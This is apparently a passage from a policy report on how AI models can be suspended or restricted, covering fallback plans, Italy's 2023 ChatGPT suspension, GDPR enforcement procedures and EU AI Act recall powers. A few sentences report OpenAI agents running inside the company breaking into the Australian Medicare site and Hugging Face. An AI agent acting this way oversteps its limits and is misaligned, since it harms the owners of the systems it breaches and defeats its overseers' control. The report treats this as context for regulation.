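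Even a short suspension can harm security teams. Anthropic had given a small group of organisations access to Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity work, and they lost it for at least two weeks, while attackers using other models were unaffected. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by the R Street Institute called the order an "own goal" for national defence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned British organisations that they can lose a model they rely on at a few hours' notice, with no transition period.

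Fallback plans can reduce the harm from a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that providers and their safety-critical customers agree in advance on a replacement, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In an emergency, the provider would contact those customers first. They also argued that contracts should allow for a shutdown, because a guarantee of continuous service could push a provider to restore a dangerous model too soon.

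Forrester recommends that customers list every process that depends on one particular model, test replacements beforehand and ask their suppliers to do the same. Replacements need testing because models behave differently. For some products the switch is simple. When Fable 5 malfunctioned in Copilot on 16 July 2026, with error rates reaching about 31%, users could avoid the problem by selecting another model or an automatic setting, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). A hospital that had checked only one model for safe use with patients could not switch as easily.

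Forrester also advises businesses to explore running models locally, to avoid external control. This is sensible protection against a mistaken suspension, but it would also stop a justified suspension from working on those models.

### Use inside the provider

A provider that ends public access still has the weights and can keep using the model internally. Repairs require some internal use. While Fable 5 was unavailable to the public, Anthropic reviewed the reported jailbreak, compared the model with others and trained the new classifier. The Commerce letter restricted this work only by barring the company's foreign staff from the model.

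Internal use of a model can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into the Australian Medicare site and into Hugging Face were running inside the company, so suspending a public product would not have stopped either break-in. To prevent this kind of harm, an authority would also have to order the provider to halt internal use. It would need access to the provider's servers or logs to check compliance, because testing the public API doesn't show what staff are running.

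Z.ai said its rollback tests covered internal deployments. O'Brien and colleagues list stronger measures, some as extreme as cutting power to the servers and destroying the model. Destroying the model would end internal use if no other copies existed, but investigators would lose the model they needed to examine.

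## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

The Garante's order against ChatGPT is unusually well documented, because the regulator published its decisions and OpenAI later challenged one of them in court. The Garante took ten days to issue the order, which kept the chatbot offline in Italy for about four weeks. The dispute over whether OpenAI had broken the law is still unresolved.

### From the leak to the order

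On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed personal details of some paid subscribers, including their names, email addresses and the last four digits of their bank cards. OpenAI said it found the fault in an open-source library and fixed it the same day, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Garante Privacy fined the company. OpenAI emailed everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy.

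The Garante learned of the leak from the press. OpenAI had reported it on 23 March to Ireland's data-protection authority instead, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Dublin. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the report on.

The Garante opened an inquiry and looked well beyond the leak. On 30 March its president signed an order limiting OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. The limitation applied with immediate effect, AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply, as IRIS Legal Observations noted. The order alleged four kinds of breach:

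- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with their data (Article 13).
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models (Article 6).
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so the company was processing inaccurate data (Article 5).
- OpenAI did not check ages, although the service was meant for people over 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers (Articles 8 and 25).

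The leak prompted the inquiry but was not one of the alleged breaches. All four problems had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most would have applied to any chatbot trained on text from the internet.

### Why the Garante could act so quickly

The Garante's four-member board normally makes the authority's decisions, but Article 5(8) of its internal Regulation 1/2000 lets the president act alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for the board to meet. The board must then ratify the president's order at its next meeting. The order lapses if the board doesn't ratify it within a month, as Lucio Scudiero explained in Il Foglio (2023). The board ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April, nine days after the president signed it.

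The Garante also didn't have to wait for a regulator in another country. When a company has its main EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority normally leads cross-border cases involving the company. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own territory.

OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as an EU establishment until 15 February 2024, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's challenge. If the Irish authority had recognised it before the order, the Garante would have had to leave the case to that authority or justify acting alone under the GDPR's urgency procedure.

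### What the order required and what OpenAI did

Newspapers called the order a ban on ChatGPT. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini objected to that description in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (Azzollini, 2023), because the order limited only the processing of data. OpenAI chose to comply by blocking access from Italy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote almost at once that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and had stopped offering ChatGPT there, according to a 1 April update in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI also refunded people in Italy who had bought a subscription in March.

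OpenAI's geoblock addressed only some of the order's complaints. It stopped the company from collecting new conversations from people in Italy and kept Italian children off the service. It did not affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used for training, and someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan and get a false answer. To remove Italians' data from the model completely, OpenAI might have had to retrain it, which the Garante never demanded.

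### The April conditions

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. On 11 April, twelve days after the original order, the board set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

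| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how their data trains the models | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and a help page covering training |
| Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Created a form for objections and deletion requests |
| Let people correct false information about them, or have it deleted if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form, but was still researching how to correct errors |
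| Show the notice to users before they register, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| Stop citing a contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their own data, if the basis is legitimate interest | 30 April | Created an opt-out form |
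| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Refused new users under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages, to take effect by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then chose an outside company |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

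The order suspended the limitation automatically from the day OpenAI met the seven conditions due by 30 April. This saved time because the board did not have to meet again, but it meant relying on OpenAI's own account of what it had done.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met all seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available again in Italy the same day. This was 17 days after the Garante set them, 29 days after the original order and 39 days after the leak.

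Some of the changes were partial. OpenAI still had no reliable way to correct a false statement inside the model. Its age check accepted whatever date of birth a user typed, though the Garante had asked for no more than that at this stage. The regulator evidently preferred to get some improvements quickly rather than wait for complete ones.

The Garante found it harder to get what it wanted after ChatGPT was back in service. On 15 May, OpenAI told the regulator it had carried out the information campaign. The national newspaper *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the company had bought space for notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It also proposed making an educational video with the Garante.

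Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans were below its expectations and unlikely to reach enough people, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

The work on age checks went more smoothly. In its May plan, OpenAI listed options including Italy's public digital identity system and credit-card checks. The Garante told it to choose one or more by 30 September. On 29 September, OpenAI said it would use Yoti, a company that can check an identity document or estimate age from a selfie. Yoti would give OpenAI only the result of the check, not the documents or photographs.

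### Effects on programmers and the use of workarounds

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the suspension as a natural experiment, since programmers in Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT while those in nearby countries kept it. They studied public activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared how this activity changed in Italy after the block with how it changed elsewhere over the same days, a method known as difference-in-differences.

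Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released their first results within three weeks of the order, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% in the first two business days, based on a sample of about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France.

The 50% figure refers only to a drop in the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program ready for others to install) on a given day. This chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. It fell only among users who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile, and their total activity on GitHub did not decline significantly. The effect had gone by the third working day.

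Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study with a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different conclusion. They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the start of the block. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

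Less experienced developers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time to answers they couldn't recognise as wrong, but say ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

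These estimates are fragile. Without an adjustment for separate time trends in Italy and the other countries, output rises significantly across the whole sample, not just among beginners. The data cover eight working days just before Easter and don't show who had been using ChatGPT. GitHub's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout.

The study gives little reason to think that the suspension seriously harmed Italian programmers, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. A similar block today could do much more harm, since programmers now give models far more of their work.

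The evidence that people sought ways around the block is firmer. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52 points, on a 100-point scale, above the level expected from trends in other EU countries. Over the working week, it averaged about 21 points above the expected level.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Ordinary use barely changed, but about 9% more people connected that week through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to detect. They could not get daily figures for VPN use, so the searches show only that people were looking for a way round the block. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, which probably made the block more effective in offices than at home.

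### Criticism and defence of the order

Critics accused the Garante of using its emergency power when there was no emergency. On the mailing list of the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, the lawyer Carlo Blengino (2023) called urgent orders of this kind useless, ineffective and harmful to Italy. In another message, which Benedetto (2023) quoted in a reply, Blengino complained that the Garante had not explained in the order why the matter was too urgent to wait for the board to meet.

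The dates support that complaint. OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days before the order, and none of the nine conditions dealt with it. The other problems had existed for four months. The Garante could have started with the milder order it used on 11 April and left ChatGPT running while OpenAI made the changes.

Some critics also suspected that the Garante was using a privacy law to address a wider worry about AI. Scudiero argued in Il Foglio that the order in effect adopted the call for a moratorium on AI, which was in the news that week. The Garante's conditions don't really support this, because they concerned notices, objections, errors and children's access, and did not prevent OpenAI from training or releasing larger models.

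The main defence of the order is that it worked. OpenAI offered to meet on the first working day after the block and made most of the changes within four weeks. On 30 March its privacy policy was available only in English, was hard to find before registering and did not cover people who had never used ChatGPT. By the end of April OpenAI had a page addressed to both users and non-users, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023).

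OpenAI made its new opt-out form available to all European users, not only those in Italy, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

Some of this might have happened anyway. OpenAI told the Garante that its lawyers had begun in January 2023 to document a legal basis for its use of data, and that it had updated its privacy policy on 14 March to mention legitimate interests. Nobody can say how quickly the company would have gone further without the block. But OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante, so a written request alone might well have had less effect.

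The order is easier to defend as a way of getting OpenAI to negotiate than as a response to an urgent danger. Children's access to unsuitable answers was the most pressing of the four complaints, yet the immediate remedy was only to ask users for their date of birth. The approach also depended on OpenAI wanting to return to Italy and being willing to block access there in the meantime. The Garante has since used the power again, including against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

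### The fine and the court case

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, adopted its final decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The decision found that OpenAI had:

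- failed to notify the Garante of the leak
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began using personal data for training
- given people too little information about what it did with their data
- failed to set up age checks
- failed to run the campaign ordered in April 2023

Inaccurate answers, one of the original complaints, were not on this list.

OpenAI disputed these findings. It said it had told the Irish authority about the leak within 72 hours and had included a breakdown of the people affected in each country. The Garante held that a company without an EU establishment must notify each national authority concerned. On training, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had begun as a free research preview and that the GDPR did not apply to the company until people in the EU started using the chatbot as a service.

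The Garante wanted proof that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before launching ChatGPT. OpenAI produced an impact assessment first drafted in February 2023 and an undated analysis of its legitimate interests, but neither proved it had done so.

The Court of Rome never ruled on these arguments. On 21 March 2025 it suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI supply a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the leak, it annulled the whole decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

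The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, if a company gains a main establishment in an EU country before a regulator adopts a final decision on its case, the case passes to that country's authority. Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante adopted its decision, so the Garante should have handed the case over.

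The Garante had argued that the opinion covered only breaches that were still continuing. It had already sent the files on those breaches to Ireland and had fined OpenAI only for breaches that were complete before February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma rejected this distinction. The opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which did not exclude others. Under the Garante's approach, a court would also have had to decide what kind of breach had occurred before deciding which regulator was entitled to investigate it. Other national authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had passed them to Ireland.

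Under the ruling, a company can change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office elsewhere in the EU. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) criticises this result. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, advises AI companies to treat the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as part of their strategy.

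There is little sign that OpenAI planned this, since it set up the Irish company before the Garante had acted. The Garante's pace mattered more, because it took ten months to bring charges and did so only 20 days before Ireland recognised the subsidiary. If it had finished the case by then, OpenAI would have had to argue the other nine grounds.

The judgment did not affect the emergency order of March 2023. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its penalty case in January 2024, when there was still no lead authority. She also noted that the GDPR's urgency procedure lets a national authority take provisional measures even when another country leads, though this exception could not justify a fine imposed a year and a half after the order.

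The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches, so that authority, rather than the Garante, may have to decide whether OpenAI was breaking the law when Italy suspended ChatGPT.

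## How European data-protection authorities act together

When Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so the Garante could act without consulting any other authority. OpenAI now has a base in Ireland, as do Meta and X. A regulator elsewhere in Europe that wants to stop one of these companies from processing personal data normally has to wait for Ireland's Data Protection Commission, unless it can show that the matter is urgent.

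### The ordinary procedure

A company with an EU base normally deals mainly with one regulator, the lead authority, in an arrangement lawyers call the one-stop shop. Under Article 60 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the processing substantially affects people. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". It must dispute either the finding on whether the company broke the law or the action proposed against it, and explain the risk to people's rights. If no authority objects, the draft binds them all.

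If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under Article 65, the Board has one month to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or two if the subject is complex. If the members still can't agree, they have two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

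These limits apply only once a draft exists. The GDPR sets no deadline for the preceding investigation, which can take years. The privacy group noyb complained about Meta's use of personal data for advertising on 25 May 2018, and the Board did not rule on the dispute until 5 December 2022. The Board also told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data. The authority challenged that instruction in the EU's General Court, which, according to noyb, dismissed its claims.

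### The urgency procedure

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets any authority concerned bypass the ordinary procedure if it sees an urgent need to protect the rights and freedoms of people whose data a company is processing. The authority can immediately order provisional measures, including a ban on processing, without anyone's permission. The measures apply only in its territory and last at most three months. The authority must promptly send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission.

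The authority asks the Board for an urgent binding decision if it wants the halt to last or to cover the rest of Europe. An authority that has taken no measures of its own can also ask for one if the responsible regulator has failed to act on an urgent problem. The Board decides by a simple majority within two weeks.

Under the test the Board set out in a 2023 decision, attached to the Data Protection Commission's *Enforcement Notice* (2023), it must find both that the company is breaking the law and that the matter is too urgent for the ordinary procedure. Its decision binds only the regulators, so the lead authority still has to issue an order to the company.

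Under Article 61, a matter is presumed urgent if one authority formally asks another for help and gets no answer within a month. This helps when the other authority is slow to respond, but not in the first month of an emergency.

The timeline below assumes 30-day months and no delays in passing on files. For the ordinary procedure, day 0 is the day the lead authority circulates its draft. For the urgency procedure, it is the day a national authority orders a halt and sends the Board a complete request.

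| Day | Ordinary procedure (Articles 60 and 65) | Urgency procedure (Article 66) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Lead authority circulates its draft decision | National halt begins, and the Board receives the request |
| 14 | | Deadline for the Board's decision |
| 28 | Deadline for objections | Lead authority issues a Europe-wide order, if the Board allows it two weeks, as in 2023 |
| 58 | Board's first deadline, by two-thirds majority | |
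| 88 | Extended deadline for a complex dispute | |
| About 90 | | National halt expires |
| 102 | Last deadline, by simple majority | |
| 132 | Lead authority adopts its final decision | |

A national halt can therefore begin on the first day, but a halt across Europe could take about four weeks even without delays. It has taken longer in practice, partly because the Board's two weeks start only when its chair and the requesting authority agree that the file is complete.

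### Hamburg against Facebook, 2021

In January 2021 the messaging service WhatsApp announced new terms. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner feared that WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook, would use WhatsApp data for its own purposes, and began proceedings in April. Meyer (2021), in *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*, saw the proceedings as a sign that European regulators were losing patience with the Irish authority's record on big technology companies.

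The commissioner banned the processing in Germany on 10 May and asked the Board on 7 June to extend the ban across the EU, according to JD Supra. The Board refused 35 days later, on 12 July. Seventeen members voted for the decision, three against, and two abstained, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *52nd Plenary meeting* (2021).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021) thought Facebook was very probably already using WhatsApp data to improve its products and keep them secure. However, the Board found the companies' user notices, written commitments and submissions so contradictory that it could not establish exactly what they were doing. It had even less information about any use of the data for marketing. It asked the Irish authority to investigate as a priority instead of requiring a ban.

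Hamburg also failed to prove urgency. It had not shown that the Irish authority had ignored a formal request for help, so urgency could not be presumed. The new terms resembled the old ones, and the Board held that adopting them did not by itself make the matter urgent. The Hamburg commissioner called the outcome "disappointing".

Facebook and WhatsApp in effect benefited from their own unclear explanations. An authority worried about a newly released AI model could easily face the same difficulty, because the provider holds most of the evidence. The Board's view of urgency would also have been a problem for the Garante in 2023 if it had needed a Europe-wide order, because most of the problems it alleged had existed since ChatGPT's launch.

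### Norway against Meta, 2023

Norway had much stronger evidence, because the Irish authority had already found a breach. On 31 December 2022, after the Board had ruled on noyb's complaint, the Irish authority gave Meta three months to find a lawful basis for its behavioural advertising, which selects ads according to what people do online. Meta had argued that it needed the data to carry out its contract with users. On 5 April 2023 it switched to claiming a "legitimate interest" for most of the processing, but regulators in several countries considered that unlawful too.

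On 5 May Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, formally asked the Irish authority to impose a temporary ban. In its reply of 2 June, the Irish authority ticked a box to indicate that it could not comply, which it later described as a mistake. It then decided to wait for a judgment due from the EU's Court of Justice on 4 July. On 11 July it provisionally concluded that Meta was still breaking the law, but it did not order Meta to stop.

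Three days later, Datatilsynet banned Meta from using either legal basis for behavioural advertising to people in Norway. The ban applied from 4 August, according to Fox Business' *Norway’s data regulator fines Meta nearly $99K per day over privacy breaches*. It was due to expire on 3 November, according to IAPP's *Norway DPA seeks binding decision against Meta's alleged behavioral advertising*.

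Meta did not comply, so Datatilsynet fined it one million kroner (about $98,500) a day from August. On 6 September the Oslo District Court refused Meta's request for an injunction against the ban. Even so, the Irish authority wrote on 13 October that Meta's processing for behavioural advertising remained "unchanged at this point".

Norway's privacy appeals board, Personvernnemnda, cancelled the fine on 20 June 2024, although the ban stood, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines*. The board's annual report, *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), explains that the fine had no legal basis because the Norwegian statute allowed daily fines only in cases that did not cross borders. Urgent orders under Article 66 always concern cross-border cases, so Datatilsynet could not enforce them with daily fines.

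Datatilsynet asked the Board for a Europe-wide ban on 26 September, 74 days after issuing its own national ban. The Board's secretariat then spent more than two weeks collecting missing documents and clarifications from Norway and Ireland. On 13 October, with the file complete, the Board gave Meta three days to comment on material it had not yet addressed. The Board decided two weeks later, on 27 October.

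This time the Board found both a continuing breach and urgency. Meta was also not complying with the Irish decisions of December 2022, and the Board saw a risk of "serious and irreparable harm" to users if the processing continued. The Board also noted that the presumption of urgency applied because the Irish authority had failed to deal with Norway's request for help within the GDPR's time limit (EDPB, 2023).

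The Board gave the Irish authority two weeks to ban the processing throughout the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The authority issued the ban on 10 November, 119 days after the Norwegian order and a week after Norway's own ban had expired. The Irish ban was to take effect a week after Meta received it. If Meta had been obeying the Norwegian ban, it could lawfully have resumed the processing under that order's terms before the Irish ban took effect. Both bans allowed Facebook and Instagram to keep operating and Meta to show behavioural ads on another lawful basis, such as users' consent.

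The Irish authority objected that Norway was trying to use Article 66 to force it to act. It said it was already enforcing its decisions by assessing Meta's plan, announced in July, to ask users for consent. Norway replied that Meta could keep breaking the law while that assessment continued. Norway's argument seems better, since Article 66 expressly covers cases in which the responsible regulator has not taken appropriate action. But the case is weak evidence that the procedure can deal with a new danger, because the authorities had spent years establishing the breach before anyone used Article 66.

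Meta also challenged the Board's decision in the General Court, along with the legality of the Board's power under Article 66(2), according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (2024).

In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (10 February 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that WhatsApp could directly challenge a binding decision of the Board, even though the decision was addressed to regulators. The judgment gave companies a clearer right to bring such challenges. The case concerned the ordinary dispute procedure, but the same reasoning could well cover urgent decisions that leave the lead authority no choice about what to order.

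### Ireland against X, 2024

The quickest of the three halts came when a lead authority went to its own country's courts. Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X processed its European users' public posts to train Grok. The Irish authority discussed this with the company at length, then applied to the High Court in Dublin under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask a judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights urgently need protection.

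X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of those posts for training. No lead authority had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, accepted that the application was urgent. She said X seemed to agree that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them only months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced on 4 September that X had made its commitment permanent, and the court struck out the case. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reported that the commitment concerned data from between 7 May and 1 August.

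The result protected users throughout the EEA because the company responsible was in Ireland, and the Irish authority did not need a decision from the Board. But the result came three months after X had started using the posts. Grok remained available because the authority was trying to stop the use of the posts for training, not the chatbot itself. The court never had to decide whether the training was lawful.

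This route depends on the lead authority wanting to act. The Irish authority went to court against X, but a year earlier it had preferred to keep negotiating with Meta. No other country's regulator could have brought the section 134 application in its place.

### The ChatGPT task force

The Board set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order, to help authorities cooperate and exchange information about possible enforcement, according to Mondaq. The task force had no power to order a halt, impose a fine or settle a disagreement between regulators. The authorities compared their investigations through it and prepared a common questionnaire for OpenAI, but each ran its own case.

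The task force published a report in May 2024, more than a year after the suspension. It gave preliminary views and left the findings about OpenAI to the national investigations. It discussed whether a company could rely on legitimate interest to collect training text from the web, and suggested safeguards such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It also said a company could not make users responsible for GDPR compliance through its terms.

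The report was firmer about false answers. Warning users that ChatGPT can be wrong helps them avoid misreading its output, but the task force did not think this was enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. It also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for a breach. These views might help an authority draft a better order, but they came far too late to guide other regulators in the first weeks after the Italian block.

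On the day its case against X ended, the Irish authority asked the Board for a more general opinion on AI training. The Board gave one in December 2024, more than three months later. It said that a model trained on personal data may still contain some of that data, so regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. It added that an authority could in some cases order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

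### After OpenAI's move to Ireland

Until the Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, a national halt on ChatGPT had no three-month limit. The disadvantage was that OpenAI might have faced different demands in every country, with only the task force to keep them consistent.

If ChatGPT had a leak today like the one in March 2023, the Garante could still block the processing in Italy on the same day, but it would have to justify using Article 66, and its order would lapse after three months. Three months would have been long enough in 2023, when the suspension lasted 29 days. The Irish authority would decide any fine, and other regulators could object to its draft decision.

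A national regulator can still act alone against a provider with no EU base, as the Garante did against DeepSeek. However, its order may be harder to enforce because the provider has no office or assets within the regulator's reach.

### The 2025 regulation on enforcement procedure

The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. It fills the biggest gap in the ordinary procedure by setting a time limit on the stage before the draft decision. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more for a complex case. A simpler form of cooperation for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. The regulation entered into force in January 2026, but its rules apply only from April 2027.

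The law also brings other authorities into a case earlier, so they can comment on the main issues before the lead authority commits to a draft. When the European Commission (2023) proposed the law, it argued that early comments would help regulators agree and make disputes at the end of a case less likely. Under the proposal, if authorities disagreed about how widely to investigate a complaint, the Board would settle that point with an urgent binding decision.

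A 15-month limit would have greatly sped up noyb's complaint against Meta, which took four and a half years to decide, but it would make almost no difference in an emergency. An authority that needed to stop a model within a week would still have to use Article 66 or persuade the lead authority to act under its national law.

### Dangers that involve no personal data

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a model's ability to find software flaws or help someone make a dangerous virus does not in itself breach it. Authorities can use the urgency procedure in Article 66 only to protect the rights and freedoms of people whose data a company is processing. Being at risk of catching the virus does not by itself put someone in that group.

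A regulator might try to reach such a model through the personal data in users' accounts and conversations. In Italy, an order about data was enough to take ChatGPT offline. But the regulator would have to identify a data-protection breach and halt the processing for that reason. If the provider handled its users' data properly, the regulator would have no lawful ground for a ban, however dangerous the model's answers were. If the breach was minor, a court might ask why it required an emergency halt.

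The GDPR is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because it does not cover people who run them at home for purely personal purposes. It also does not cover national security, so a government that feared an attack on its defence networks would need other powers.

Some dangerous incidents involve personal data, such as a model revealing private details from its training data, or the sexualised images that people made with Grok. In others, the authority may not know at first whether personal data is involved. If an AI agent broke into a European government website, as OpenAI's agent did with one in Australia, the data-protection authority would have to find out whether the files the agent read contained information about identifiable people. A break-in that exposed only the website's server passwords could be more dangerous than one that exposed a list of names, yet the authority might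 have no power over it.

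## Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall under EU law

The EU AI Act covers dangers unrelated to personal data, such as a model's ability to find software flaws. It has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A national authority can often order a system, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, off its country's market. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and its main power is to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

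### The procedure for AI systems

Under *Article 79* of the Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must promptly require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other EU law on the product sets a shorter limit. The company must take the same action everywhere in the EU where it supplies the system.

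If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures on its own market, such as prohibiting, withdrawing or recalling the system. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must also restrict the system in their countries.

If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the company and the authority that took the measure. It then decides under Article 81 whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure. Some of the time limits are much shorter for practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

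| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority evaluates the system | No time limit | No time limit |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Authority notifies the others of its provisional measures | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Others object | Within 3 months of notification | Within 30 days of notification |
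| Commission decides on a disputed measure | Within 6 months of notification | Within 60 days of notification |

One country can act faster than the table indicates, because its authority may give the company one day to act and, in an urgent case, may skip the usual ten-day hearing. Its provisional measure has no fixed expiry date, while a national halt under the GDPR's urgency procedure lapses after three months. The rest of the EU may have to wait half a year if there is an objection.

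The evaluation is probably the hardest step to speed up, because the authority has to show both that the system is dangerous and that it breaks the Act. Two other articles help with this. Article 80 lets the authority check a provider's classification of a system as not high-risk. Article 82 lets it require a company to reduce the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and the Commission then reviews the measure.

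Authorities have few breaches of the Act to find for now, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before December 2027, an authority that finds a hiring tool unreliable will struggle to show that it breaks the Act.

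From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus extended the Act's prohibited practices to AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and to systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban also covers a general image generator if people can easily make such images with it and it lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority acting against a small company's "nudify" app could therefore use the 30-day and 60-day limits.

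### What the Omnibus changed about supervision

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises the best-known chatbots under the AI Act. The Omnibus gave it exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. This includes ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. A national authority still supervises an insurer's customer-service assistant built on an OpenAI model, because the assistant and the model come from unrelated companies.

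The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Its exclusive role over companies' own systems has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts.

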